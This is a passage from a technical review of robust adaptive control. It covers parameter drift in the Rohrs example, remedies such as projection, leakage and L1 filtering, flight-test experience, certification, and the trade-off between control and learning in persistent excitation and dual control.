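He applied the method to the Rohrs plant with very fast adaptation and calculated that the leakage coefficient must be at least 0.117 for stability. At 0.426 the loop has a phase margin of 45°, but his formula implies that the output then settles about 10 per cent short of a constant command. He noted that plain leakage and the e-modification also stabilize the plant if their coefficients are large enough, but that the designer has to find the minimum values by trial and error. However, his calculation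 uses the transfer function of the whole plant, including the fast pair of poles that the designer is assumed not to know.

### Projection

Projection sets a hard limit:

dk/dt = x² while k < 15, and dk/dt = 0 once k reaches 15.

The full rule would let k fall again if the update pointed inwards, which never happens in this example. With several parameters, the rule removes only the part of the update that points out of the allowed set, so the parameters can still move along its boundary. Egardt used projection in one of his algorithms in the 1970s, before the Rohrs simulations.

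In the example, the gain reaches 15 after about 1,100 seconds and stops, with x at 0.067, and no disturbance can push it past 15. Projection also leaves the original update rule unchanged inside the set, so if the correct parameters lie there, the controller still removes the error completely when there is no disturbance.

The designer needs to know the set in advance. It must contain parameters that work, and the real loop must remain stable at the limit. A designer who didn't know about the two lags might have chosen a limit of 50, and k would then have passed 20 at the same time as before. If the plant were dx/dt = 5x + u, a limit of 4 would be too low to stabilise it.

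A gain limit that keeps the loop stable can still allow poor performance. At k = 15 the example has a phase margin of only 8 or 9 degrees, and an oscillation loses about a third of its amplitude in each cycle. Under a persistent disturbance the gain will drift to the limit and stay there, so the loop has to perform acceptably at the limit as well as remain stable.

### A disturbance at the critical frequency

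A constant disturbance is an easy test because more feedback makes it less visible. At 10 radians per second more feedback amplifies the disturbance, as it did at 16.1 radians per second in the Rohrs plant. With k frozen, a disturbance of sin 10t produces an oscillation in x of amplitude

2/(20 − k),

which is 0.1 at very low gain, 0.2 at k = 10 and 0.4 at k = 15.

| Update rule | dk/dt | Gain with d = 1 | Largest safe constant d | With d = sin 10t |
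|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x² | passes 20 after 2,700 s | none | passes 20 after about 1,300 s |
| Dead zone | x² if \|x\| > 0.1 | stops at 10 | just under 2 | passes 20 |
| Leakage | x² − 0.001k | settles at 10 | 2.8 | passes 20 |
| e-modification | x² − 0.01\|x\|k | settles at 10 | just under 4 | passes 20 |
| Optimal control modification | x² − 0.1x²k | approaches 10 | any | approaches 10 |
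| Projection | x² if k < 15 | stops at 15 | any | stops at 15 |

The dead zone, the leakage and the e-modification all handle a constant disturbance of 1 easily, but fail under a sinusoid of the same amplitude. With the dead zone, the oscillation at k = 10 is twice the width of the zone, and k then passes 20 in about three minutes. The proofs for these rules are correct, but they assume a plant without the two lags. In such a plant, feedback reduces disturbances at every frequency. To choose a threshold or a leakage rate that also works at 10 radians per second, the designer would need to know something about the lags.

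If the leakage rate doubles to 0.002, the outcome under the sinusoid depends on the starting point. The averaged equation is then

dk/dt = 2/(20 − k)² − 0.002k,

which has a stable balance at k = 3.8 and an unstable one at k = 10. A gain that starts at 9 returns to 3.8. A gain that starts at 11 rises until the loop is unstable. The set of starting points from which a system returns to normal is its region of attraction. A local stability result covers only such a region, which may be small, unlike the global proofs of the late 1970s.

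### Ioannou and Kokotovic's region of attraction

Ioannou and Kokotovic's 1982 analysis has this form, and their simulations show that it sometimes takes little to leave the region. Their plant has an unstable pole at +4 and a neglected fast part that acts roughly like a delay of 2μ seconds. A constant feedback gain stabilizes the plant if it lies between 4 and 1/μ − 4, so the upper limit is 16 for μ = 0.05.

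They first had the controller regulate the plant to zero with no disturbance, command or leakage. With μ = 0.05 and an adaptation rate of 5, the output converged to zero when it started at 1 but diverged when it started at 2.4. It also diverged from a start at 1 when they raised μ to 0.07 or the adaptation rate to 30. As in the one-gain example, the update rule here can only raise the gain, so a large initial error can push the gain past its limit before the feedback reduces the error.

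They then added a command and leakage. With μ = 0.05 and a command of 3 sin 10t, leakage rates of 0.02 and 0.06 did not prevent instability, but a rate of 0.08 did. They reported that no leakage rate kept the output bounded when they raised μ to 0.08, or when they kept μ at 0.05 but raised the initial tracking error from 1 to 2.5. Leakage can therefore keep a loop stable, but only if the loop starts within a region that depends on the command, the adaptation rate and the speed of the neglected dynamics.

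Their theorem for the modified rule states that, for small enough μ, all signals that start inside a certain region converge to a smaller set around perfect tracking. The region grows as μ shrinks and, as *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* also states, becomes the whole space when the neglected dynamics are infinitely fast. Theorists call this result semi-global because any starting point is safe if the neglected dynamics are fast enough. But an engineer is given the plant's fast dynamics and may have to start from any point. Ioannou and Kokotovic suggested setting the leakage rate equal to an upper bound on μ, if the designer has one.

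### Why unmodeled dynamics are harder than disturbances

The Lyapunov function shows where the region comes from. The term xd from a bounded disturbance grows only in proportion to x, so −Kx² outweighs it once x is large. Unmodeled dynamics also act like a disturbance, equal to the difference between the control the plant receives and the control the designer intended. But this difference grows with the control signal, which is k times x, so its contribution can grow like kx². No fixed multiples of −x² and −k² can outweigh that term when x and k are both large, so leakage works only while at least one of them is small enough.

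Signal normalization, the division by signal size that the Goodwin–Ramadge–Caines controller already used, attacks the growth directly. In the simplest form the example becomes

dk/dt = x²/(1 + x²).

Normalization does not stop drift. With d = 1, it delays k passing 20 by only 20 seconds, because x is small and the denominator is close to one. Normalization matters when signals are large.

Praly (1984), in *Robust Model Reference Adaptive Controllers, Part I*, combined normalization with projection for discrete-time controllers. At each step, his normalizing signal keeps a fixed fraction of its previous value and adds the squared size of the current inputs and outputs, with a floor so that it never reaches zero. This memory is necessary because lags respond to past inputs. In an oscillating loop, x can pass through zero when the delayed control is near its peak, and a denominator of 1 + x²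 would then be far too small.

Praly assumed that the unmodeled effects are at most a small multiple of this remembered size, plus a constant. After division by that size, they are bounded whatever the signals do, so they affect the update rule as a bounded disturbance, which projection can handle. He proved that all signals stay bounded from any starting condition if the multiple is small enough and the plant's frequency response meets a further condition.

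He acknowledged that a controller with fixed parameters does not need the further condition. His theorem therefore does not cover adaptive control of some plants that a fixed controller within the projection set would stabilize. He left open the question of how many plants this excludes.

Normalization also slows learning when signals are large, which may be when the gain most needs to change. Take the plant dx/dt = 5x + u, ignore the lags, and start from x = 1 and k = 0. With the original rule, x peaks at about 5. With the normalized rule, k can rise by at most 1 per second, so it takes more than five seconds to reach 5, where x stops growing. By then x has reached several hundred thousand. Because x comes down afterwards, the run is still a success by the standard of a boundedness theorem.

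### Global results with projection

Matsutani and colleagues showed in 2011 that projection alone, without normalization, gives a global result when the controller can measure all the states in the design model. They first show that the parameters stay within their limits whatever the plant does. The control signal is then at most a fixed multiple of the state and the command. The troublesome product kx² is also at most a fixed multiple of x², so the proof reduces to comparing quadratic terms.

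Their condition for boundedness has the form

4 β_m β_η θ_max λ_max < 1.

Here β_m depends on the reference model, λ_max is the largest possible input gain of the plant and θ_max is the limit on the feedback parameters. The factor β_η measures the strength of the unmodeled dynamics divided by their speed. Doubling the allowed range of the parameters therefore halves the unmodeled dynamics that the theorem tolerates. The result also applies to time delays, but the condition then essentially requires the uncertain plant to be stable without any control.

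Matsutani and colleagues wrote that the other robust update rules could not have produced this global result. This is true of their own argument, which needs a parameter bound that does not depend on the error, but it is probably too strong as a general claim. In *A New Leakage Term in the Adaptive Law*, Blažič, Matko and Škrjanc had already reported a proof of global stability for plants with unmodeled dynamics and disturbances, using a leakage term that depends on the signals.

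Hussain and colleagues used projection in a different way for a first-order plant,

dx/dt = ax + v,

where v is the control signal after it has passed through the unmodeled dynamics. The controller adapts one feedback gain, and the designer knows only that |a| is at most some number A. The projection limit must exceed A plus the speed of the reference model, so that the allowed range includes the ideal gain. The real loop, with its unmodeled dynamics, must also be stable when the gain is frozen at the limit with the sign of negative feedback, for every possible a.

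The proof follows the gain and the error through a cycle. If the error becomes large, the update rule moves the gain towards strong negative feedback at a rate that grows with the square of the error, while the error can grow only at a rate proportional to its size. Above a certain error, the gain therefore outpaces the error and reaches its limit first. At the limit, the loop behaves like a stable system with nearly fixed gains, so the error stays bounded. The gain can leave the limit only when the error is no larger than the greatest output of the reference model, and if the error later becomes large again, the same sequence repeats.

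In this proof, the adaptive loop is safe because a large error drives k to its limit, although k's upward drift to its limit looked like a defect that the designer has to tolerate in the one-gain example.

Rohrs's fast pair of poles satisfies the conditions for a suitable limit. With the reference model's pole at −3 and A = 1, the limit can lie anywhere between 4 and about 26. With A = 5, it must lie between 8 and 13.6. Above A = 6.6, no limit satisfies both requirements. The range of limits that the fast part of the plant allows therefore narrows as the designer's uncertainty about the slow part grows.

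The theorem is narrower than the Rohrs simulations in two respects. It assumes that the designer knows the plant's input gain and adapts only one gain, whereas Rohrs's controller adapted two. It also covers any bounded command but no external disturbance, and such a disturbance drove four of the six Rohrs runs. The limit on the gain would still stop the drift in those runs, but showing this takes a separate argument.

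### Bounded signals and acceptable transients

All these theorems guarantee that signals remain bounded, but some of the bounds are very large. Hussain and colleagues give a formula for the largest error in the first phase of their cycle. For a plant with a = −1 and Rohrs's fast pair, a gain limit of 6, an adaptation rate of 1 and a command that brings the reference model to an output of 1, the formula gives a bound of more than 250. An actual run might never come near that value, but the theorem does not rule it out, and on most machines an error of even 5 would trip a safety switch. Faster adaptation lowers the bound in this formula, but in Ioannou and Kokotovic's analysis it shrinks the region of attraction.

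In *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, Rosa, Shamma and colleagues tested gain limits on the Rohrs plant, with a command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t. They observed that capping the gains could stabilize the loop, but very wide limits can leave it unstable and very narrow ones can make it perform poorly. Their alternative finds the limits during operation. They divided each gain's range, from −50 to 50, into steps of 2 and treated each pair of steps as one controller. A supervisor monitors the recent size of the plant's inputs and outputs, and disqualifies any controller that fails to reduce it during a trial period.

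In their simulation, the supervisor disqualified two controllers and then found one that kept the loop stable for the rest of the 2,000 seconds. The supervisor needed no model of the plant and no bound on the disturbance. It assumed only that at least one controller on the list stabilizes the plant. But each unsuitable controller has to run for a while before the supervisor can disqualify it. Rosa and colleagues warned that if a bad controller makes the output grow quickly and the trial period is long, the transients may be unreasonable in practice, even though the supervisor eventually finds a good controller. A shorter trial period limits the transients but may disqualify controllers that would have stabilized the plant given more time.

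## Filtering the adaptive signal, and what flight tests showed

A faster update rule corrects wrong gains sooner, which shortens the transients, but it also makes the loop less tolerant of delay. Every computer-controlled machine has some delay in its sensors, calculations and actuators. L1 adaptive control, first published in 2006, is meant to remove this trade-off by placing a low-pass filter between the adaptive estimate and the actuator.

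### How fast adaptation uses up the delay margin

The time-delay margin is the longest delay that can be added to a loop before it goes unstable. It equals the phase margin, in radians, divided by the frequency at which the loop gain is one. Fast adaptation lowers the phase margin and raises that frequency.

Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, show this on the plant

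dx/dt = −x + u + d,

where d is an unknown disturbance. The controller applies u = r − q, where q is its estimate of d, and updates the estimate by dq/dt = γ(x − x_m). This special case is an ordinary integral controller, so its margins are easy to calculate. For large γ, the loop gain equals one at about √γ radians per second, where the phase margin is only about 1/√γ radians. The delay margin is therefore about 1/γ seconds: 0.1 seconds at γ = 10, but one millisecond at γ = 1,000.

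In MRAC, the delay margin also depends on the size of the signals. As in the Rohrs example, adaptation acts like integral feedback whose gain grows with the square of a constant command, so doubling the command can cut the delay margin to about a quarter with γ unchanged.

Nguyen derived the same limit for MRAC, whose delay margin goes to zero as the adaptation rate goes to infinity. In his simulation of an unstable first-order plant with fast adaptation, a delay of 2 milliseconds was enough to destabilize the loop. His optimal control modification tolerated a delay of 280 milliseconds on the same plant, but the output settled at 1.5 when the command was 1.

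Before L1 control, designers mostly searched for an adaptation rate that was a workable compromise. According to Hovakimyan and colleagues, the US Air Force and Boeing used large numbers of randomized simulations in the late 1990s to find the best rate for each flight condition.

### Predictor, update rule and filter

As an example of L1 control, let the plant be

dx/dt = −x + u + θx,

where the designer knows only that θ lies between −3 and 3. The plant should behave like dx_m/dt = −x_m + r.

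The controller's computer runs a **state predictor**, a copy of the plant model that uses the current estimate h in place of θ:

dp/dt = −p + u + hx.

The plant and the predictor receive the same control signal, so u drops out of the equation for the prediction error e = p − x:

de/dt = −e + (h − θ)x.

The update rule is dh/dt = −γex, with projection to keep h between −3 and 3. If the predictor starts at the measured state, the usual Lyapunov argument shows that |e| never exceeds 6/√γ for any control signal. At γ = 10,000, this bound is 0.06. The bound alone does not guarantee that the loop is stable, because x and p could grow without limit while staying close together.

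MRAC would apply r − hx to the plant directly. The L1 controller passes it through a **low-pass filter** of bandwidth ω_c first:

du/dt = ω_c(r − hx − u).

The estimate can now change very quickly while the actuator receives only the slow part of the correction. The fast loop runs through the predictor and the update rule, which are both software, so the plant's unmodeled lags affect it much less. Hovakimyan and colleagues argue that sensor noise and the processor then limit how large γ can be, while the filter determines the robustness.

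In the disturbance example, as γ grows, the filter raises the phase margin to nearly 90° and the delay margin approaches 1.57/ω_c seconds instead of zero. *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller* (2006) presented this kind of result as the first attempt to quantify the delay margin of adaptive loops in general.

The filter reduces the gain margin, however. Without it, the margin in this example is infinite because the lag never reaches 180°. Hovakimyan and colleagues report that the filter lowers the margin to a factor of two. More generally, when adaptation is fast, a filter with bandwidth ω_c gives a factor of 1 + 1/ω_c, so a bandwidth of 10 radians per second would leave room for only a 10 per cent rise in the loop gain. With the filter, the lag reaches 180° near √γ radians per second, far above the filter's bandwidth.

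### Choosing the filter bandwidth

The filter has to be fast enough to stabilize the plant. If θ = 3, the plant is dx/dt = 2x + u. With very fast adaptation, the characteristic polynomial of the loop is

s² + (ω_c − 2)s + ω_c,

so the loop is stable only if ω_c exceeds 2. The published stability condition is stricter. It uses the L1 norm, which is the largest ratio of a system's peak output to its peak input, and it gives the method its name. In this example the condition requires ω_c to be at least about 3.7.

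A very wide filter again produces a fast, high-gain loop with little tolerance of delay:

| Filter bandwidth (rad/s) | Delay margin (s) | Amplitude of x under a disturbance of sin t |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The delay margin is largest at a bandwidth of about 4. Raising the bandwidth further improves disturbance rejection but reduces delay tolerance, as in any fixed-gain loop. Faster adaptation doesn't change this trade-off.

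### Is the controller still adaptive?

A few lines of algebra explain the main criticism of the method. The predictor's equation can be solved for the adaptive term, hx = dp/dt + p − u. Putting this into the filter's equation gives

du/dt = ω_c(r − p − dp/dt).

Apart from a constant set by the starting values, integration gives

u = −ω_c p + ω_c ∫(r − p) dt.

The estimate h no longer appears, which leaves a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the most common fixed controller in industry, acting on the predicted state p instead of the measured state x. When adaptation is fast, p is almost equal to x, so the L1 controller is almost a fixed PI controller whose gains depend only on the filter and the reference model.

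Ortega and Panteley show in *L1–“Adaptive” Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control* that the L1 controller equals a PI controller plus a decaying disturbance, and that it cannot stabilize a plant that this PI controller fails to stabilize. *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014) states the convergence result for plants of any order and at any adaptation rate, so the criticism is not limited to infinitely fast adaptation.

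*When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?* (2014) contrasts L1 control with MRAC, which can stabilize some systems that no fixed linear controller can. L1 control lacks that advantage. In the example above, no choice of γ stabilizes a loop with θ = 3 and a filter bandwidth below 2.

The Rohrs plant is a good test of the criticism. Hovakimyan and colleagues simulated an L1 controller on it with γ = 1,000, and all signals stayed bounded under sinusoidal commands at 16.1 and 8 rad/s. For step commands of 1, 2 and 3, the response scaled with the command. MRAC with leakage, tuned for a step of 1, responded quite differently to the larger steps.

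With their settings, the same algebra gives the fixed controller

u = −2.5x + 7.5 ∫(r − x) dt.

This controller has two constants and no adaptation, yet it passes the benchmark that MRAC failed. By the Routh criterion, it stabilizes Rohrs's plant, including the fast pair of poles, and the loop gain could rise 4.4-fold before the loop became unstable. Because the loop is linear, its response also scales with the command.

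Other critics doubted that the filter was useful. Jafari, Ioannou and Rudd (2013), in *What is L1 adaptive control*, called the published comparisons with MRAC misleading and noted that adaptive control had used filters before. *L1-Adaptive Control* found that adding the filter to standard MRAC worsened both performance and robustness on a simple plant. The loss of gain margin in the disturbance example is consistent with this finding, but the increase in delay margin at high adaptation rates is not.

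Proponents defend the method by its guarantees. *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* says the method's main contribution is separating estimation from control, which allows arbitrarily fast adaptation while the delay margin stays above zero. Hovakimyan and colleagues had themselves derived a limiting controller without the unknown parameters and compared it to a disturbance observer, a standard fixed design. They present the resemblance as useful because it lets designers choose the filter with established methods. *Adaptation is Unnecessary* quotes an opposing paper that accepts that a non-adaptive linear controller can approximate the L1 controller but calls the two architectures "fundamentally different".

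The architectures differ, but algebraically the adaptive part can have little effect on the plant. The guarantees hold, but they are largely those of a well-designed PI controller. The two controllers can still behave differently when p stops following x, for example because the estimate has reached its projection limit.

### The X-15-3 and its gain changer

Adaptive flight control began long before these methods. The third X-15 rocket plane carried Honeywell's MH-96 system, which had to work in both thin and dense air. Control surfaces have more effect in dense air, so the feedback gains must fall as the aircraft descends. The MH-96's gain changer raised a gain until the loop began a small, steady oscillation, called a limit cycle, and lowered the gain if the oscillation became too large. It did this without estimating any parameters of the aircraft.

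On 15 November 1967, during the aircraft's 65th flight, an electrical disturbance degraded the control system during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of its path and entered a spin at about Mach 5. The pilot, Michael Adams, came out of the spin in an inverted dive. The MH-96 then entered a limit cycle that kept the gain changer from lowering the pitch gain as the air became denser. The pitching grew until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

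The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, with the electrical disturbance adding to the pilot's workload. Nguyen writes that unstable adaptive control contributed to the crash. That explanation fits the last phase of the flight better than the spin before it. In 2010 Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky revisited the accident in simulation and found that a modern adaptive controller, designed from a Lyapunov proof, stayed stable in a failure that their model of the MH-96 could not handle.

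That simulation cannot show whether a different controller would have saved Adams, who was already in a spin when the limit cycle began. The MH-96 needed an oscillation to find the right gain, and it failed when the oscillation became too violent for its gain changer to handle, so the accident was not an early case of Rohrs's parameter drift.

### A neural network on NASA's F-15

Nearly forty years later, NASA tested a learning controller on a modified F-15. A fixed controller calculated the commands from a model of the aircraft, and a neural network added a correction. The network's weights changed in flight according to the difference between the aircraft's actual and desired responses.

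To imitate damage, the engineers had the software freeze one of the stabilators, the moving halves of the horizontal tail, so that a pitch command also rolled the aircraft. Pilots then flew in formation, with and without adaptation. In their 2007 report, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes of NASA found that adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but that pilots tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In such an oscillation, the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and reinforce it.

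The flights show that a neural network can adapt on a piloted jet and partly compensate for a sudden fault. They also show a weakness that a stability proof covering only the aircraft and controller would not reveal. The pilot forms a second feedback loop with its own delay, and an adaptive controller changes the aircraft responses that the pilot has learned to expect.

### Rohrs's counterexample in flight

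The most direct flight test of the Rohrs mechanism used a small unmanned aircraft. In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010) connected adaptive controllers to the aircraft's commercial autopilot and let the controllers modify the turn-rate command. Most of the team worked on L1 control, but it included Lena Valavani, a co-author of Rohrs's original papers.

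The team created the unmodeled dynamics in software by passing the measured turn rate through a second-order system with a natural frequency of 1.5 rad/s and a damping ratio of 0.45. This was a harder test than Rohrs's fast, well-damped pair of poles because the added lag fell within the aircraft's own bandwidth. The total lag reached 180° at about 1.6 rad/s, and the team used a command at that frequency.

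The researchers compared MRAC with four adaptive gains, the same controller with the e-modification, and an L1 controller with a filter bandwidth of 0.6 rad/s. Before adding the artificial dynamics, they had tuned the MRAC and L1 controllers in simulation to have the same delay margin, about 0.15 seconds.

In flight, the MRAC gains drifted slowly even without the added dynamics. With the added dynamics, they drifted until the controller commanded turn rates above 100 degrees per second. When the team made adaptation 1.5 times faster, the gains drifted slowly at first and then diverged after 110 seconds. With the e-modification, the aircraft stayed stable but could not follow even the constant part of the command.

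The L1 controller also remained stable. It followed the constant part of the command but not the 1.6 rad/s oscillation, which was well outside its filter's bandwidth. In one flight, the team let MRAC destabilize the loop and then switched to L1 control, which restored stability in about 1.5 seconds.

Ground simulations with the real flight hardware added two revealing failures:

- The team simulated a lightly damped bending mode at 10 rad/s and added a disturbance at the same frequency. MRAC recovered the first time, but the same disturbance destabilized it when it returned, because the gains had changed in between.
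- With the left aileron locked at −6°, MRAC recovered in about 20 seconds and then went unstable when the aileron started working again. L1 control took 15 seconds to adjust to each change. The autopilot without any adaptive controller recovered from the locked aileron in about 20 seconds.

In turbulence, the L1 controller's estimate reached its projection limits, which the team had set too tightly, and the control signal oscillated at about 1 Hz for three seconds.

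These tests are good evidence that Rohrs's instability occurs on a real aircraft with realistic noise. They are weaker evidence for adaptation as the cure, because the team did not fly the equivalent fixed controller. With the settings they report, the L1 controller approaches

u = r − 0.4y + 0.6 ∫(r − y) dt,

where y is the measured turn rate. Nobody can tell from these flights whether the adaptive version did better than this PI controller would have done. The autopilot also limited the commands it passed on. Xargay and colleagues wrote that without these limits they would probably have lost the aircraft in one of the simulated MRAC runs.

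### What certification asks for

According to Hovakimyan and colleagues, certification of commercial flight control relies on gain and phase margins, calculated at every operating point for controllers whose gains follow a fixed schedule. US military specifications typically require a gain margin of a factor of two and a phase margin of 45°. Matsutani and colleagues also say that an adaptive controller needs guaranteed performance under changes in gain and delay before it can be certified for flight.

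Conventional adaptive controllers fit this practice badly because their margins change with the gains and the signals. Rohrs's loop had generous margins at its starting gains, and the MRAC controller on the unmanned aircraft had the same delay margin as the L1 controller that outlasted it. Xargay and colleagues list three obstacles: the response is hard to predict, there are few ways to analyse robustness and performance, and designers lack systematic rules for trading one against the other. They consider it insufficient for practical use to prove that signals stay bounded, or even that the error eventually vanishes.

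Regulators have since begun to write guidance for machine learning, but mostly for models that stop changing before approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper covers models trained offline and leaves out learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. An adaptive controller that changes its gains in flight therefore still needs a separate case for approval.

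L1 control makes part of that case easier, because engineers can calculate the margins of its limiting PI controller in advance. But a certification engineer who accepts those margins could reasonably ask why the aircraft shouldn't use the PI controller instead.

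## Excitation, exploration noise and dual control

Filters, leakage and projection limit the damage that wrong gains can do, but they don't supply the information needed to correct the gains. That information has to come from the signals in the loop. Good control therefore conflicts with good learning, because a controller that regulates well keeps those signals from varying much and so has little to learn from.

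### What the signals have to contain

An adaptive controller multiplies each parameter by a measured signal. Collect these signals in a vector w. The vector is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a level α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

∫ w(τ) w(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ α I, integrated from t to t + T,

where I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that for any unit vector v, the integral of (vᵀw)² over the window is at least α. Each v is a direction in which the parameters could be wrong, and vᵀw is the signal that would expose the mistake. Every direction therefore has to receive some energy in every window.

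The first-order controller from the beginning has gains k_y and k_r, so w contains y and r. With a constant command, y settles at r, and the integral of wwᵀ over a window of length T becomes r²T times a 2×2 matrix of ones. The component of w in the direction (1, −1)/√2 is (y − r)/√2, which is zero, so the data determine the sum of the gains but not their difference.

The command r = sin 3t removes the gap. The reference model 3/(s + 3) makes y lag r by 45° with an amplitude of 0.71, so neither signal is a multiple of the other. Averaged over a cycle, the weakest direction receives an energy of 0.095 per second. At 0.1 radians per second the excitation condition still holds, but y is almost a copy of r, and the weakest direction receives about 340 times less energy. A constant command generally determines one parameter and each sinusoid two, but the excitation level α matters as much as the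 number of parameters the command can determine.

### One bursting cycle

Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The plant is

y(t+1) = θy(t) + u(t) + a,

where θ is unknown and the designer has left out the constant a. The controller applies u = −hy + y₀, where h is its estimate of θ and y₀ is the set point. It updates h in proportion to y(t) times the error in predicting y(t+1), divided by a constant plus y(t)².

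As an illustration, let a = 0.1 and y₀ = 0, and set the adaptation rate to 0.5 and the constant to 1. Write q for the error h − θ. The loop is then

y(t+1) = −q y(t) + 0.1,

and each step adds 0.5 y(t) y(t+1)/(1 + y(t)²) to q. The estimate thus rises when two successive outputs have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs.

If the estimate starts at its correct value, q = 0, the output settles at 0.1. The output has the same sign at every step, so q rises. A larger q shrinks the output to 0.1/(1 + q), so regulation appears to improve while the estimate gets worse. After about 470 steps, q reaches 1 and the output has fallen to 0.05.

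Beyond q = 1, any deviation changes sign at each step and grows. An oscillation far too small to measure can reach a size of 1 by the time q is 1.2. The output is then so large that the prediction error is mostly due to q, and the offset of 0.1 hardly affects it. Over the next five steps, q falls from 1.2 to 0.39, while y goes through −1.1, 1.1, −0.6 and 0.4 and then drops almost to zero. q then drifts back up to 1 over about 350 steps.

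During the burst, the error peaks at more than 20 times its level in the quiet period. A set point of 0.5 would prevent the burst, because the estimate would then settle at q = a/y₀ = 0.2, which is wrong but harmless. One constant signal provides enough excitation here because there is only one parameter to estimate.

Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several widely used identification algorithms can burst in this way and then subside. He proposed inputs with rich spectra as the remedy. A reviewer objected that the algorithms in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich do not burst. Twenty years later, Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005) still listed bursting among the failures that engineers needed explained and remedied before they could trust adaptive control.

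Tsakalis (1997) argues in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* that a better update rule cannot remove the problem entirely. He considers any estimator that finds the right parameters when the data are clean and the excitation is persistent. Suppose the true gain is 2, the input is 0.01 sin t and a disturbance of −0.01 sin t enters at the output. The measured output is then 0.01 sin t, which is what a plant with a gain of 1 would produce, so the estimator converges to 1. If the input then jumps to 1, the prediction is wrong by 1, a hundred times the size of the disturbance. If the initial input is smaller, a proportionally smaller disturbance causes the same error. The worst error depends on how wide a range of parameters the designer allows, and it does not shrink as the disturbance shrinks.

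This is a worst case, in which the disturbance is proportional to the input. It still shows why persistent excitation alone is not enough. Even 0.01 sin t is persistently exciting for one parameter, but the excitation also has to be large compared with the disturbance.

A dead zone wide enough to cover the disturbance would stop this false learning if the plant were constant, but Tsakalis proves that this protection fails when the plant changes slowly. While the input is zero, the true gain can move anywhere in its range without affecting the output, and the resulting error appears only when the input returns. Neither a boundedness theorem nor a small average error rules out large peaks in this error. Tsakalis thought there was at best a remote possibility that any adaptive controller could guarantee a useful bound on peak error without some condition on excitation.

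### Choosing an input partly to learn from it

In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum made the conflict between control and learning part of the design problem. In his approach, dual control, the controller chooses each input both for its effect on the plant and for the information it will provide about the plant. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe dual control as a mixture of caution and probing, and call the right mixture the grand goal of adaptive control.

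Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem with a one-state plant whose input gain is uncertain. A numerical version is

x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t) + noise,

where x is now 1 and should be 0. The controller's belief about b is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. Control effort costs nothing.

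Certainty equivalence treats the mean as the truth and applies u = −1/0.5 = −2. Cautious control minimizes the expected square of the next state, which gives

u = −(mean × x)/(mean² + variance) = −0.4.

After the step, the variance of the belief about b is 1/(1 + u²), so larger inputs leave less uncertainty about b. The last row of the table below comes from minimizing the expected next x² plus twice the remaining variance.

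| Rule | Input | Expected next x², without noise | Variance of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Certainty equivalence | −2.00 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| Cautious control | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Reward for learning | −0.86 | 1.06 | 0.58 |

Certainty equivalence learns quickly, but only by accident, and its expected loss is four times that of applying no input. Cautious control is the best choice if only one step remains, but it can stop learning altogether. If the variance of b were 25 instead of 1, the cautious input would be −0.02 and would reduce the variance by only 1 per cent. High uncertainty keeps the controller's inputs too small to produce the information that would reduce it, which control theorists call the turn-off phenomenon. The lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (DTU Compute, Technical University of Denmark, 2024) conclude that cautious control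 suits plants with nearly constant parameters but generally not plants whose parameters vary.

An exact dual controller avoids turn-off by planning several steps ahead. It treats its estimates and their uncertainty as part of the state to be controlled, alongside the physical state. It then weighs any immediate harm an input does to performance against the better inputs that the resulting information will allow later. *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Wittenmark, 1995) describes this solution as quite easy to characterize but numerically demanding.

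The problem becomes difficult when the horizon is two steps. The best second input depends on the updated mean and variance of b, and both are ratios of polynomials in the first input. The controller must average the resulting cost over all values of b and the noise. This average has no closed form, so Klenske and Hennig estimated it by random sampling. The expected cost had two minima, one on each side of zero, so the controller did best by deliberately applying a nonzero first input.

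Longer horizons need dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and stores the lowest cost for every possible belief. If the belief about n parameters is a normal distribution, it consists of n means and n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances. That is five numbers for two parameters and 65 for ten. A grid with ten values for each number would have 100,000 points in the first case and 10⁶⁵ in the second, before counting the physical state.

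*A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control to avoid the curse* (2020) compares dynamic programming with a method based on optimal control theory. The two produced similar costs on problems with one or two dimensions. With three dimensions, dynamic programming needed such a coarse grid that its cost was 43.0, against 35.3 for the other method, and in other cases it could not be computed. The study also includes a plant where two opposite models are initially equally likely, so the expected effect of any input is zero. A controller that does not account for future learning would neither act nor learn for the whole run.

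Exact theory has since advanced, but only for simplified problems. In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) study a plant with no dynamics, whose output is the input times unknown parameters, plus noise. They show that for any input, the squared length of the mean estimate plus the total variance stays constant on average, so an experiment converts uncertainty about the parameters into spread in the future estimates. They then replace the normally distributed prediction errors with a discrete distribution of the same mean and variance. For this approximate problem, they use the identity to prove that the optimal cost exists, that it is unique among costs of limited growth, and that standard iterations converge to it. They leave open how close its solution is to that of the original problem.

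### Practical substitutes for exact dual control

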